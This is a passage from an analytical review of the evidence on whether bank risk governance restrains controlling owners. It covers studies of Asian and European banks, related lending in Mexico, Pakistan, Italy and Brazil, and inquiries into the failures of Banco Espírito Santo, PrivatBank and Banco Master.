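Private banks have 13 significant results out of a possible 20, and state banks have 5, so the conclusion holds on a simple count. But four of the five results at state banks concern credit risk, which is the main risk for a commercial lender and the one most exposed to political favours. Having a CRO was associated with lower credit risk only at state banks. At private banks the estimate had the opposite sign and was not significant. If CROs at state banks had no real influence, credit risk is where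 one would least expect a significant result.

The comparison at state banks is fragile, however, because only about 45 of their 544 observations (8%) had no CRO, so a few unusual banks could produce the result.

Counting significant results is also an unreliable way to compare the two groups, because a result can be significant in one and not in the other even when the two estimates are statistically indistinguishable, especially if one group is smaller. The state sample had 545 observations for most measures and the private sample about 930. Abid and colleagues estimated the two groups separately and did not report a direct test of the difference between them.

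### Estimates too large to believe

Some of the figures behind the private banks' better record cannot be right as printed. The average private bank had an operational risk of 0.014, yet Abid and colleagues estimate that having a CRO lowers it by 0.87, about sixty times the average. They also report that a CRO raises Tobin's Q, a measure of a bank's market value relative to its assets, by 16.8, although the highest value in their whole sample is 2.1. In one observation, provisions are almost three times total loans. Errors of scale or transcription may explain some of this, but the figures give little support to the claims about operational risk and market value at private banks.

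Abid and colleagues ran a second analysis to guard against reverse causation, the possibility that a bank's risk shapes its risk function instead of the other way round. They used a bank's earlier figures to predict its present governance, so that this year's losses cannot directly explain whether it has a CRO this year. The estimates for private banks are far smaller in this analysis. The effect of having a CRO on operational risk shrinks to 0.002 and is no longer significant.

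The second analysis goes against the paper's conclusion about state banks. State and private banks with an independent CRO both had significantly lower risk on all four measures. Having a CRO was again associated with lower credit risk only at state banks. On these figures, the CRO's independence matters at both state and private banks, and the difference between them is much less clear than the paper suggests.

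The second analysis is not decisive either. One standard check on the method returned near-perfect values for the state banks, which is usually a warning sign because the check becomes less reliable when an analysis uses too many predictors for a small sample.

### Independent of whom

A further difficulty is that Abid and colleagues define an independent chief risk officer (CRO) in two ways. In explaining their reasoning, they describe a CRO who reports directly to shareholders and sits on the governing board, but in their data they classify a CRO as independent if the CRO reports directly to the board.

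At a widely held bank, it may matter little whether the chief risk officer (CRO) reports to the board or to shareholders, since both arrangements take the CRO out of the chief executive's control. At a controlled bank, a CRO who reports to shareholders may be reporting to the owner. A CRO who reports to the board may also be doing so indirectly, because the owner chose the directors. The variable therefore measures independence from management, as American tests of director independence do.

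If state banks with an "independent" chief risk officer (CRO) take less risk, this may be because the ministry wanted an official who could tell it what the managers were doing. The CRO would then be an effective check on managers but not on the state. The figures fit equally well with a CRO who stands up to ministers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

The measure of credit risk is ambiguous in a similar way. Provisions rise when a bank admits that loans have gone bad. A CRO who persuaded the bank to recognise its losses would therefore raise the ratio, at least for a time, and would look worse in the data than one who let the bank pretend the loans were sound.

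### Conflicting results from other banks

Other studies of board committees have found mixed results. Abid and colleagues cite Lee and Hooy (2020), who found that a board monitoring committee reduced risk-taking at state-owned banks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these committees are symbolic at such banks. They also cite Aslam and Haron (2020), who found that Islamic banks in Asia performed worse when they had a risk management committee. Battaglia and Gallo (2015) studied listed Chinese and Indian banks during the financial crisis and found that banks with larger risk committees had better accounting results but lower market values.

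Researchers also disagree on whether state banks are riskier. Some studies find that political lending leaves state banks with worse loans, while others find that private banks take more risk because they pursue profit. In the Asian sample, private banks had higher provisions, 6.1% of loans against 3.3% at state banks, and slightly lower Z-scores. State banks had more volatile returns and lent out more of their deposits. Laeven and Levine found no significant difference in risk between state-controlled banks and others after accounting for the size of the owner's stake.

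Some of this disagreement is to be expected because "state bank" covers both a very large listed bank in China and a small lender in Sri Lanka. China and India together account for half of the 68 state banks in the Asian sample, and Bangladesh alone accounts for almost a quarter of the private banks. Abid and colleagues found broadly similar results when they left out these three countries, but they did not separate state from private banks in that check.

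### Directors tied to other shareholders

If directors elected by the owner are weak monitors, directors who answer to someone else should do better. *Implications for bank risk when directors are related to minority shareholders* (Barry, Lepetit and colleagues, 2022) tested this at listed banks in 16 Western European countries from 2003 to 2017. The sample had 103 banks by the final year.

Barry and colleagues counted a bank as closely held if any shareholder had more than 5% of it. That threshold is low, since a holder of 6% can seldom choose a board, but most of the owners held much more, and the biggest shareholder had 41.5% of the votes on average. The results were similar when they raised the threshold to 10%. They also found no significant difference between banks where controlling shareholders held at least half of the shares and the other banks. The study is therefore relevant to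 banks with a real controlling owner.

Directors counted as minority directors if they worked for a shareholder with a stake of less than 5%, were such a shareholder, or shared an uncommon surname with one. Employment accounted for about 86% of the cases. Past employment also counted, but with less weight. About two thirds of the banks had at least one minority director, and those banks averaged about four on a board of fifteen.

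Banks with minority directors were less risky on two measures based on share prices. Their stock was less volatile, and they had a greater distance to default, which estimates how many standard deviations the value of a bank's assets is above its debts. When Barry and colleagues matched each bank that had minority directors with similar banks that had none, annual volatility was 0.38 for the banks with minority directors and 0.46 for the others. A method like the second analysis of the Asian banks also showed lower risk on both measures.

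By contrast, the proportion of directors whom the banks reported as independent had no significant relation to risk. Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument predicts this pattern.

The lower risk is more surprising. Small shareholders lose from diversion but can gain from a gamble with insured deposits, so Barry and colleagues had thought that directors representing them might increase risk. But minority directors had no significant relation to non-performing loans or to the riskiness of a bank's assets under the capital rules. Banks that had them were worth more in the market but were no more profitable. Investors may simply have worried less about diversion when other shareholders were represented on the board. That would steady the share price without changing the bank's loans, and the finding would then be evidence more about trust in the owner than about lending.

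### Which minority directors, and who chose them

Barry and colleagues examined which minority directors were linked to lower risk. Risk was lower only where at least one minority director later won a seat on another company's board, which the researchers took as a sign that the director cared about reputation. This supports the view that reputation disciplines directors, but the cause could run the other way, because companies are more likely to recruit directors from a bank that has stayed out of trouble.

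The study also reports that minority directors reduced risk only when at least three had financial expertise, but 98% of the observations met that condition, leaving few others for comparison. The evidence on legal protection is more useful. The association between minority directors and lower risk appeared mainly in countries where the law protects small shareholders less well, so these directors may matter most where shareholders can expect little help from the courts.

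The study's largest gap, which Barry and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could not find out who had nominated the directors. A fund manager whose employer holds 3% of a bank might have won a seat against the owner's wishes, or the owner might have invited an old business partner who holds a small stake. The study counts both as minority directors, but only the fund manager answers to other shareholders in the way reformers propose.

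Spain and Italy might have helped separate the effect of minority directors from the owner's choice to admit them, because both have rules or codes that promote seats for minority shareholders. In Spain, 94% of the banks had minority directors, who held 44% of the seats on those boards. Barry and colleagues left the two countries out as a check and found the same result, so Spain and Italy do not drive the finding. But this also means that the finding holds where owners had more freedom to decide, and an owner who freely admits outsiders may have little to hide.

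Barry and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the minority directors chaired the board or sat on its audit committee, though they did not look at risk committees. Being on the board may matter more than holding a particular post, but the study cannot show what the directors did there.

### Who wanted the committee

Reverse causation affects all these comparisons to some degree. A bank's risk may influence who owns it. Small shareholders find it hard to monitor a risky bank, so such a bank may end up with one large owner who can. Among other remedies, Laeven and Levine predicted each bank's ownership from that of other banks in the same country, which one bank's risk is unlikely to affect. They also checked 200 of the banks again in 2005 and found that ownership had hardly changed except after events such as mergers, so it does not seem to follow short-term changes in risk.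 Their results held up, but they describe them as initial and descriptive.

Comparisons of governance are more prone to confounding than comparisons of ownership, because an owner can create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer within months. Suppose ten banks have controlling owners. Five of the owners are cautious, set up strong risk committees and run banks with a Z-score of 20 (a higher score means a safer bank). The other five are reckless, have no committee and run banks with a Z-score of 10. Even if the committees do nothing, the banks with committees will have twice the Z-score of the banks without them. Adjusting for size, country and capital will not remove the difference, because none of these measures the owner's attitude to risk.

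The error can also run in the other direction. A supervisor who finds bad loans may order the bank to appoint a CRO. The CRO then arrives as the losses appear in the accounts, so the appointment is associated with high risk in the data. Using a bank's past figures partly corrects for this, but not when the same owner has shaped both the governance and the lending for decades.

The American mandate largely avoided this difficulty because Congress, rather than the banks, decided which banks needed a committee. A comparable study of banks with controlling owners would need a law that required risk committees or minority directors at only some of them, such as those above a certain size. Even then, a fall in risk would not prove that the committee had restrained the owner as well as the staff. If risk stayed the same, the owner might have overruled the committee, or the managers might have needed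 no restraint. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using average figures, which do not show what the owner wanted.

### Banks that look safe until they fail

The data can also leave out banks that failed or were taken over. Abid and colleagues kept only banks with figures for all eight years. This would have excluded any bank that collapsed or disappeared in a rescue during that time, and such banks provide the clearest evidence of a risk function that failed. Laeven and Levine lost many banks to mergers, acquisitions and failures when they repeated their analysis with risk measured after 2001.

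False accounts are a harder problem, because the bank stays in the sample and looks healthy. Suppose the earlier bank, with assets of 100, equity of 8 and a Z-score of 18, has lent 10 to worthless companies that its owner secretly controls. When interest falls due, the bank lends them the money to pay it. The accounts then show borrowers who pay on time, and the bank reports a steady profit, no non-performing loans and no need for provisions.

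The bank has actually lost 10, so its equity is −2 and it is insolvent, yet its Z-score is still 18. The invented interest may raise the score by making profits smoother than those of a bank that reports accurately. If the bank has a CRO and a large risk committee, a study using these data would count it as a success for risk governance.

Measures based on share prices help only if investors suspect something. To detect this kind of lending, a researcher has to look beyond the totals and examine who borrowed, on what terms, and whether they paid with their own money.

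## What loan records show about lending to owners and their allies

A loan record shows the borrower, the interest rate, the collateral (property the bank may seize if the borrower doesn't pay) and the payments the bank received. With enough records, researchers can compare a bank's loans to its owner with its loans to strangers, or see which of two banks treats the same company better. They can't make either comparison from bank-wide risk scores.

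Every loan on record passed whatever credit approval the bank had. If loans to the owner were cheaper than other loans and failed more often, the staff who approved them either missed the problem or gave in to pressure. The records leave out the loans a bank refused, so they can't show how often the approval process stopped bad loans.

### Loans to the owners of Mexican banks

*Related Lending* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Zamarripa, 2002) studied Mexican banks that the government had sold by 1992, mostly to families who already controlled industrial companies. A devaluation in December 1994 set off a deep recession, and most of the banks failed or changed hands between 1994 and 1999.

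The banking supervisor required each bank to list its 300 largest loans and, from December 1995, to declare which borrowers had ties to the bank. Related borrowers were the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, their relatives, companies where any of these people was a director or officer, and companies in which the bank held shares. La Porta and colleagues checked the declarations against lists of company directors and found few errors. Related borrowers accounted for 20% of the lending on the banks' lists at the end of 1995.

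The researchers sampled about 90 borrowers from each of 17 banks, half of them related to the bank where possible, and followed the loans until the end of 1999.

| | Unrelated borrowers | Related borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average real interest rate (floating-rate peso loans) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Loans with collateral | 84% | 53% |
| Average value of collateral | 2.9 times the loan | 1.2 times the loan |
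| Loans with a personal guarantee | 66% | 48% |
| Loans that defaulted | 37% | 66% |
| Average recovery on bad loans | 46% | 27% |
| Average recovery on all loans | 79% | 49% |

Differences between the borrowers do not explain these gaps. After adjusting for size, debt, industry and the lending bank, among other things, La Porta and colleagues found that related borrowers paid about 4 percentage points less in interest. With a similar adjustment that also included profitability, their loans were 33 to 35 percentage points more likely to go bad. (The paper's abstract describes them as "33% more likely to default", which understates the gap if read as a ratio.)

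The timing of the loans is also suspicious. At the banks that later failed or changed hands, related borrowers' average share of large private-sector loans rose from 15% a year before the change of control to 27% when it happened. At the surviving banks, the share hardly changed over a comparable year. The owners had also taken out a lot of money relative to what they had paid. At the average bank, large loans to related borrowers came to $1.50 for every dollar the buyers had paid for control, though the median was $0.72.

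### Why the loans fail in a recession

La Porta and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which an owner can refuse to repay the bank but loses the bank by doing so. The owner therefore compares two amounts:

repay if: cash-flow rights in the bank × value of the bank's equity ≥ cash-flow rights in the company × amount owed

Suppose an owner has 20% of the cash-flow rights in a bank and 80% in a company that owes the bank 10. Repaying the loan costs the owner 8. In a good year the bank's equity is worth 50 and the owner's share is worth 10, so the owner repays. In a recession the equity falls to 20 and the owner's share to 4, so the owner does better by keeping the 8 and giving up the bank.

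The diversion example in the theory section assumed that the owner's company would never repay its loan. In this model, the company repays reliably as long as the bank prospers and defaults just when other borrowers are failing too. A chief risk officer who looked only at the company's payment history in a good year would find nothing wrong.

### The case for lending within a group

One reasonable argument for related lending is that a banker who sits on a borrower's board knows more about its prospects than a stranger could learn from its accounts, and may be able to stop a bad project early. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux, whom La Porta and colleagues cite, argued that in New England after the American Revolution, information about outsiders was so poor that lending to insiders may have been safer. On this view, related borrowers deserve lower rates and looser collateral requirements because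 they are safer borrowers.

The Mexican defaults contradict the simple form of that argument. A more careful version could still hold if related loans do better than others in an ordinary recession and worse only in a rare catastrophe, perhaps because these borrowers depend heavily on one bank. Cheap loans to them could then be sound on average, and data from the 1995 crisis would make the loans look worse than they usually are.

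La Porta and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Mexico had six devaluations of at least 20% in real terms between 1970 and 1995, so such crises were not rare. Related borrowers who received their first loan after the devaluation, when bankers already knew how bad conditions were, defaulted about as often as those who had borrowed earlier. Among related borrowers, individuals and privately held companies got better terms than companies listed on the stock exchange, although they were much more likely to default. Better information does not easily explain these terms, but they make sense if owners favoured the companies in which they probably had the largest stakes.

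I think who controls whom matters more than how much the bank knows about the borrower. Optimistic accounts of close banking ties often draw on Germany and Japan, where banks influenced industrial companies. In Mexico, the people who controlled industrial companies also controlled the banks. The banker may know the borrower equally well in both cases, but a Mexican owner who knew a loan was bad could still gain from making it.

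*Family Business Groups and Organizational Structure* (Bunkanwanicha, Gupta and Wiwattanakantang, 2014) covers 49 listed banks and finance companies in Thailand, nearly all of them part of family groups, in the years before the 1997 Asian crisis. Banks further down a family's pyramid of companies expanded their loans about 50% faster than those higher up and were less profitable, even though the families' stakes were similar at both levels. The study found no relation between profitability and the gap between a family's votes and its cash-flow rights. Families kept about 70% of the upper banks through the crisis but lost almost all of the lower ones to nationalisation or sale.

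Bunkanwanicha and colleagues conclude that families used the banks lower in their pyramids for risky lending so that a failure would not bring down the rest of the group. They argue that pyramids are not just a way for families to divert money. But their data cover loan growth rather than individual borrowers, so they can't rule out that some of the money went to the families' own companies. Even if their explanation is right, supervisors have cause for concern, because a family whose other businesses would survive a bank's failure has less reason to listen to the bank's risk officers.

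The Mexican results should not be applied to every country either. Mexico guaranteed all deposits, supervised banks laxly and gave lenders weak legal means of collecting debts. In the 2003 journal version, La Porta and colleagues claim only that related lending amounts to looting in "some important settings". But their evidence does show that inside knowledge of the borrower does not protect the bank when the insider profits from the default.

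### Politicians' companies in Pakistan

A state-owned bank is more likely to favour a politician's company than one belonging to its owner. Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, used records of all corporate lending in Pakistan from 1996 to 2002. They excluded foreign banks and state-owned borrowers, which left more than 93,000 firms and 91 banks, 23 of them government-owned. They counted a firm as politically connected if a director had the same full name as a candidate in the 1993 or 1997 national or provincial elections. Name matching produces some errors, but these should make the measured effect smaller.

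Connected firms had loans about 45% larger than those of comparable firms. Their default rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of other firms at government banks, but no higher at private banks.

Politically connected firms might get larger loans simply because they need more credit, so Khwaja and Mian looked at firms that borrowed from both government and private banks. A firm's need for credit is the same at either. Government banks generally lent these firms more than private banks did, and the difference was 29% greater for connected firms. It was also greater for firms whose politicians had won more votes. When a politician gained office, his firm shifted some of its borrowing from private banks to government ones.

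Khwaja and Mian found evidence against the explanation that politicians' firms took on risky projects of value to the public. The bias towards connected firms appeared only at government banks that were supposed to run on commercial lines, and not at those with an explicit social purpose, such as lending to small farmers. It was also just as strong when the firm was in a different province from the politician's constituency, where it could do little for his voters.

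The study describes how political influence reached the people who approved loans. The government appointed the chairman, president and board of each state bank, and the board set policy on both credit and staff. Politicians could therefore have a loan officer promoted, transferred or removed. Every bank faced the same regulations and could look up a borrower's credit history in the same central database, so the problem was not a lack of information. In terms of the four powers, staff at government banks had the power to know, but they risked their posts if they used it to refuse a politician.

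Private ownership does not always prevent political favours. *The Political Economy of Bank Lending* covers all commercial loans in Mexico from 2003 to 2012 and treats firms as connected when a senator from their home state chairs an important committee. Connected firms received larger and cheaper loans with less collateral, and they defaulted more often. Private banks evidently made such loans too, since a World Bank blog post on the research discusses why they would do so. The private banks' good record in Pakistan also concerns politicians' firms, so it does not show how those banks treated their own owners.

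### Party politics in Italian lending

State banks can also show favouritism by giving small discounts to sound companies. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, compared credit lines from 1991 to 1995 at 43 state-owned Italian banks, 40 private ones and two that the government privatised during that period. She paired each loan from a state bank with one from a private bank, using the same company wherever it borrowed from both. Otherwise she chose a company of similar size in the same industry and region, with the same credit score, which both banks could see.

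State banks charged 0.23 percentage points less than private banks on average. After Sapienza adjusted for differences between the banks, such as their size and bad loans, the discount was 0.44 points. The discount was similar for companies that borrowed from both kinds of bank. These companies were using only a small part of their credit lines at private banks, so state banks were not relieving a shortage of credit.

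An interest-rate discount alone does not prove political interference. State banks gave bigger discounts in Italy's poorer south, which might have been a deliberate regional policy. Fotak found a discount of about 0.21 percentage points on loans that state-owned lenders made jointly with other banks, and he interprets his results mostly as state lending correcting a market failure.

Sapienza's stronger evidence comes from elections. She identified the party ties of the chairmen of 36 state banks and found that a bank charged less in areas where its chairman's party was stronger. This held when she compared loans from the same bank and to the same firm, so general inefficiency or regional policy is a less likely explanation. The appointments were openly political until at least 1993, and on one day in October 1992 a single committee filled 72 senior posts at state banks. But the discount she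 found is far smaller than the one Mexican owners gave themselves, and charging a lower interest rate is much less dangerous to a bank than making a loan that is never repaid.

### Elections and jobs in Brazil

*The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* (Carvalho 2013) has one of the clearer designs for separating political lending from ordinary lending, although Carvalho could not follow individual loans. Brazil's national development bank lent mainly to large manufacturers in sectors the government had listed as priorities. The president appointed the bank's chief executive and board and could dismiss them at will. If the president wanted to help allied state governors win re-election, lending should have risen in their states before close races, and only eligible firms should have responded.

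Carvalho found that the bank's lending in states with allied governors rose by about 27% over the four years starting the year before the election. Large firms in priority sectors expanded their local workforce by 7% to 10%, mostly one to two years before the vote. Firms that could not rely on the bank's loans showed no such change, and neither did firms in states where the governor had won the previous election easily. Companies with plants in several states then grew more slowly elsewhere, so the loans seem to have moved jobs between states more than they created them.

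Defaults at state banks do not necessarily mean that politicians diverted the money. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied a later episode in which Brazil's commercial government banks expanded lending to increase competition. More of their loans defaulted, but private banks cut their rates and employment grew at a fairly low cost per job. A government may reasonably accept some losses for a public purpose. The evidence from Pakistan and Italy is different because the favours there followed the political connections of particular borrowers and banks.

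### Limits and board votes

Until February 1995, Mexico allowed a bank to lend related borrowers up to 20% of its loan portfolio. After that, the limit was an amount equal to the bank's net capital. For a bank with loans of 100 and capital of 8, the limit fell from 20 to 8. Yet at Serfin, the third-largest bank, related borrowers' share of large private-sector loans rose from 11% in 1993 to 35% when the bank changed hands in 1999. The legal limits were based on total loans and later on net capital, so these shares don't show whether Serfin exceeded them.

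A loan needed special approval, by a majority of the board, only if it exceeded 1% of the bank's capital for a company or 0.2% for an individual. No rule stopped directors from voting on loans to themselves. Because the threshold applied to each loan, an owner with several companies might stay below it by splitting the borrowing among them.

Requiring directors to abstain from decisions on their own loans might not have helped much. At Serfin, 12 of the 20 largest private-sector loans went to related parties, mostly companies that directors controlled or owned. Eleven of the 44 directors were related to one another by blood or marriage. If one director had abstained, others who also borrowed from the bank would have decided on the loan, and they had good reason to be generous. Audits of some failed Mexican banks also found that associates of one bank had borrowed from a second bank, whose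 own associates borrowed from the first. A supervisor enforcing a limit on loans to a bank's own insiders would miss this arrangement unless it examined both banks together.

Mexico is a poor test of how well strict limits work because its rules had large gaps and enforcement was weak. None of the loan studies discussed here isolates the effect that a related-party limit, a board vote or an independent director has on loans to a controlling owner.

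Researchers could use a change in the law to measure how board rules affect lending to owners. In *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking*, Barone, Schivardi and Sette (2024) studied an unexpected Italian ban on directors who sat on the boards of more than one bank. They compared the rates that different banks charged the same company, and found that rates at banks which had shared directors fell by 0.14 percentage points relative to those at other banks. Rules about who may sit on a board can therefore change loan rates, although this ban dealt with competition between banks. A similar study of lending to owners would compare their loans with other loans at the same bank, before and after a country required interested directors to abstain.

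### What happened inside the credit department

The Mexican cases include some direct evidence of how banks made bad loans. An official responsible for collecting these loans told a newspaper that related loans lacked required legal documents, that banks had not properly registered the collateral, and that nobody had tracked how borrowers used the money. An auditor working for the Mexican congress reported that loan officers had knowingly accepted false or worthless collateral, including buildings that had never been built and aeroplanes that could not fly.

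At least some staff therefore knew what they were approving. As in Pakistan, the failure looks more like a lack of power to refuse than a lack of information. But the loan records don't show whether anyone objected, whether any objection reached the board, or what happened to the person who made it.

The studies of Mexican, Pakistani and Italian loans don't show what a modern risk function would have done, because the loans date from the 1990s and early 2000s, before most of the present rules on risk committees and chief risk officers. They do show that owners can influence lending despite ordinary credit controls, and in Mexico and Pakistan the losses were large. But the studies seldom record the advice of a risk committee or chief risk officer, so readers can't tell whether risk staff said nothing or objected and were overruled. The evidence for that is in minutes, internal letters and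 staff testimony, which usually become public only after a bank has failed.

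## What inquiries found at failed founder and family banks

Inquiries into five failed banks give some evidence of what risk officers knew and whether anyone listened to them. The banks were Banco Espírito Santo in Portugal, PrivatBank in Ukraine, Banco Master in Brazil, Baoshang Bank in China and Saigon Commercial Bank in Vietnam. A founder, a family or a private business group controlled each one.

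The evidence varies in weight. A court's findings after a trial stand unless a higher court reverses them. Parliamentary committees and central banks draw conclusions without the safeguards of a trial, and a central bank may also be defending its own record as supervisor. Charges and civil complaints present one side's case. London judges have ruled on the central facts of the PrivatBank case, but many of the Brazilian police's allegations about Banco Master are still under investigation.

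### Banco Espírito Santo and the family's debts

The Espírito Santo family controlled Banco Espírito Santo (BES) through a pyramid of holding companies that also owned hotels, farms and property. Ricardo Salgado, a great-grandson of the founder, ran the bank for more than twenty years and was the dominant figure in the family's other companies.

BES had a risk department, an executive director responsible for it and an audit committee of non-executives. It had no legal duty to set up the board risk committee that European law now requires, because Portugal did not put that rule into national law until October 2014, two months after the bank collapsed.

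The trouble began outside the bank, at Espírito Santo International, a Luxembourg company near the top of the pyramid. The company depended on short-term borrowing, and BES sold much of this debt to its own customers. An accounting review that Portugal's central bank ordered in late 2013 found that the company had left about €1.3 billion of debt out of its accounts. A parliamentary inquiry later linked Salgado to the manipulation of accounts since 2008, according to Portugal Resident's *Parliamentary inquiry in BES banking disaster presents "preliminary report"*. The central bank fined him €4 million in 2016 over the sale of the family's debt, and the courts upheld most of the fine.

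Customers who had bought the debt hoped that someone else would guarantee it. In a letter to the inquiry, Banco de Portugal (2015) concluded that the securities did not carry the guarantee at issue and that, under the issuers' own documents, the buyers bore the risk.

A risk function would struggle to detect this form of diversion with its usual tools. If a bank lends 5 to its owner's company, the loan appears on its books and counts towards a limit. If its branches instead sell 5 of the company's debt to depositors, the bank has no recorded exposure to the company, and its Z-score and share of bad loans stay the same. The bank bears the loss only if it later compensates the customers, which it may have to do to keep their trust.

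From December 2013 the central bank tried to separate BES from the family's companies. Portugal's public prosecution service, the Ministério Público, alleges that between then and June 2014 the accused evaded restrictions on the bank's governance, partly to benefit some BES employees. The trial on these charges opened in Lisbon in October 2024.

Salgado left in July 2014, and his successors soon found two letters in which the bank had promised to protect Venezuelan investors in the family's debt. The bank had issued the letters without following its approval procedures and had not recorded them in its accounts. BES then reported a loss of about €3.6 billion for the first half of the year, roughly €1.5 billion more than the central bank had expected. The same day, the central bank suspended the executives in charge of risk management, compliance and internal audit. Four days later it moved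 BES's sound business to a new bank, with €4.9 billion of capital from a resolution fund.

The suspensions show that the supervisor had lost confidence in the executives meant to check the bank's management, but they do not prove that those executives had done anything wrong.

Of the four powers, the risk staff's power to know was limited because the family's holding company kept false accounts. They could not use their power to refuse on a letter that never reached them. One early warning came from Pedro Queiroz Pereira, an industrialist in a dispute with the Espírito Santo family, who took documents about the holding company to the central bank in 2013. Salgado could not dismiss him because he did not work for the bank.

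The inquiry also criticised the central bank, Banco de Portugal. Portugal Resident reports that the member of parliament who drafted the preliminary report called its actions "less than adequate" and said its governor had failed to pass key information to other regulators in time. Banco de Portugal replied that an internal note showed it had been assessing whether the failed bank's directors were fit for their posts. It said that, because of professional secrecy, it could not give parliament the note without the consent of the people named in it.

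### PrivatBank's two credit committees

Ihor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov founded PrivatBank in 1992, and by 2008 each owned roughly 45% of it. The bank held about a third of Ukraine's individual deposit accounts when the government nationalised it in December 2016.

The bank, now owned by the state, sued both men in London. On 30 July 2025 the High Court found them liable for fraud in a case covering 270 loans to 46 borrowers, according to ZN.UA's *How Kolomoiskyi and Boholiubov Lost in the High Court of London*. In a further judgment that November, the judge set the principal at $1.76 billion, after allowing for assets returned to the bank (Trower, 2025, *JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank v Igor Valeryevich Kolomoisky & Ors*).

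The Court of Appeal rejected the owners' appeal on 22 May 2026. PrivatBank (2026) puts the total they owe, with interest and costs, at more than $3 billion. Both men have since taken the case to the UK Supreme Court, where the dispute is more about the law than about how the bank made its loans. *Kolomoisky (Appellant) v JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank and another (Respondents)* (2026) lists among the questions whether a bank can still claim for stolen money that the defendant repaid with the proceeds of a second theft.

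The London case covered only part of the bank's losses. Ukraine's central bank also hired Kroll, an investigations firm, to examine the ten years before nationalisation. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Kroll confirms* reports that the bank lost at least $5.5 billion and that more than 95% of its corporate lending went to parties related to the former shareholders. It describes a "bank within the bank", in which hundreds of employees arranged new loans to repay old ones and disguised where the money went.

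Kroll's *Banking Investigation Ukraine* says the detailed findings remain confidential, so the public has only the central bank's summary, which does not mention a risk committee or a chief risk officer. The central bank had supervised PrivatBank throughout the ten years of the fraud, so an account that stresses how well the fraud was hidden also helps excuse the central bank.

The fullest public description of how the loans won approval is the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2020), which seeks the seizure of interests in an office building in Kentucky. Its contents are allegations. It describes two credit committees at PrivatBank. The committee for consumer credit met in person, consulted the bank's written policies and asked for documents. The other committee handled loans to the owners' companies through an electronic system, and its members' only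 part in approving loans was to click "approve".

One committee's file on a legitimate loan of several million dollars might include a thick volume on the collateral, while the other's file on a loan to the owners' companies could be a single page. Internal paperwork for one $14 million loan showed that the borrower had provided no collateral. The committee approved the loan the same day, and Bogolyubov signed it as chairman of the supervisory board, the body that oversaw the managers.

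If the complaint is accurate, PrivatBank assessed outside borrowers competently under the same regulations that governed its lending to insiders. Its failure therefore did not come from a general lack of skill. A supervisor who inspected only the consumer committee would have found working credit controls.

From at least 2010 until mid-2015 the two owners held two of the three seats on the supervisory board, which chose the managers and the auditor and approved large loans. Such a board could not have formed a risk committee with a majority of independent directors. The bank added board members in late 2015, but the owners' votes still let them remove anyone they disliked.

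According to the complaint, employees who objected lost bonuses, work or their jobs. PrivatBank paid the highest wages in its region, so dismissal was costly. At least 59 shell companies listed bank employees as officers or directors. Employees who had signed papers for these companies had a further reason not to go to the authorities.

PrivatBank's owners had been told about the bank's lending to related parties. Euromaidan Press' *PrivatBank finally beat its own billionaires* describes a central bank audit which found that such lending took up over 70% of the bank's assets. Bogolyubov, the chairman, responded by voting to reappoint the same managers and calling their performance satisfactory. The trial judge considered this the opposite of how a chairman who had known nothing would have reacted.

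In this case the supervisor's report changed nothing because it went to the board members it criticised, who would also have received any report from a chief risk officer.

Officials outside the bank also faced pressure. According to the judgment, Kolomoisky threatened Kateryna Rozhkova, a deputy governor of the central bank, and told her he had "very long arms". Three Ukrainian agencies later investigated her for commissioning the forensic audit, according to a newspaper report cited in Central Banking's *Ukrainian security investigating deputy governor*.

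It may never become clear whether any risk officer at PrivatBank objected in writing. PrivatBank quotes the judge's findings that Kolomoisky deliberately had data destroyed and that Bogolyubov made a practice of destroying relevant documents. Neither man gave evidence at the trial, and both maintain their innocence. Kolomoisky was in prison in Ukraine awaiting trial on separate charges when the judgment was issued in November 2025.

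### Banco Master and thirty-one notices

Daniel Vorcaro controlled Banco Master for almost eight years. The bank grew by selling certificates of deposit that paid up to 140% of Brazil's interbank interest rate, or 14% if the interbank rate was 10%. Brazil's deposit guarantee fund, which other banks finance, covered each saver for up to R$250,000, so insured savers had little reason to question such rates.

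Much of the money went into loans that public employees and pensioners repay from their wages and benefits. These loans take years to bring in cash, so Master sold many of them to other banks, mainly the state-controlled Banco de Brasília.

Brazil's central bank noticed problems early. Correio Braziliense (2026) obtained an internal report by its supervision department, which had identified systematic breaches of the rules since 2022. Together with Estado de Minas' *Caso Master* (2026) and Brasil 247's *BC alertou Banco Master sobre liquidez meses antes da liquidação*, which relays reporting by the news site G1, it gives this sequence:

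| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | The central bank sends Master 18 notices |
| 2024 | It sends 13 more |
| November 2024 | Master signs an undertaking to correct its problems and has 180 days to do so |
| March 2025 | Banco de Brasília announces a plan to buy 58% of Master |
| April 2025 | The central bank calls Master's measures insufficient, and Master asks the deposit guarantee fund for help |
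| May 2025 | The 180 days run out |
| July 2025 | The central bank reports suspected crimes to federal prosecutors |
| September 2025 | It vetoes the sale to Banco de Brasília |
| 17 November 2025 | Police arrest Vorcaro as he prepares to fly to Dubai |
| 18 November 2025 | The central bank orders Master's liquidation |
| January–March 2026 | It liquidates two related companies that it had hoped to sell |

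The 31 notices told Master to set aside more for losses, raise capital and improve its management. Many concerned its repeated failure to hold the required share of its time deposits at the central bank. A bank that can't meet this requirement is short of cash, and the supervision department later called the failure a clear sign that Master could not meet its commitments.

Master had more than R$90 billion of assets on paper and R$4 million in cash when the central bank closed it, according to Último Segundo (2026). Brasil 247 reports that Master had more than R$100 million of immediate operating commitments and owed the central bank about R$2 billion in compulsory deposits.

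According to Estado de Minas, a federal police report of September 2026 says that Master transferred about R$17.5 billion of loans to Banco de Brasília between July 2024 and October 2025. Police found no proof that at least R$12.2 billion of these loans were real. They suspect that Master invented loans to individual borrowers and sold them to raise money.

Selling invented loans hides losses differently from repaying old loans with new ones, as PrivatBank did. Once Master had sold a loan, the buyer bore the loss from missing payments, and Master's own accounts showed cash. Its ratio of bad loans might even have improved.

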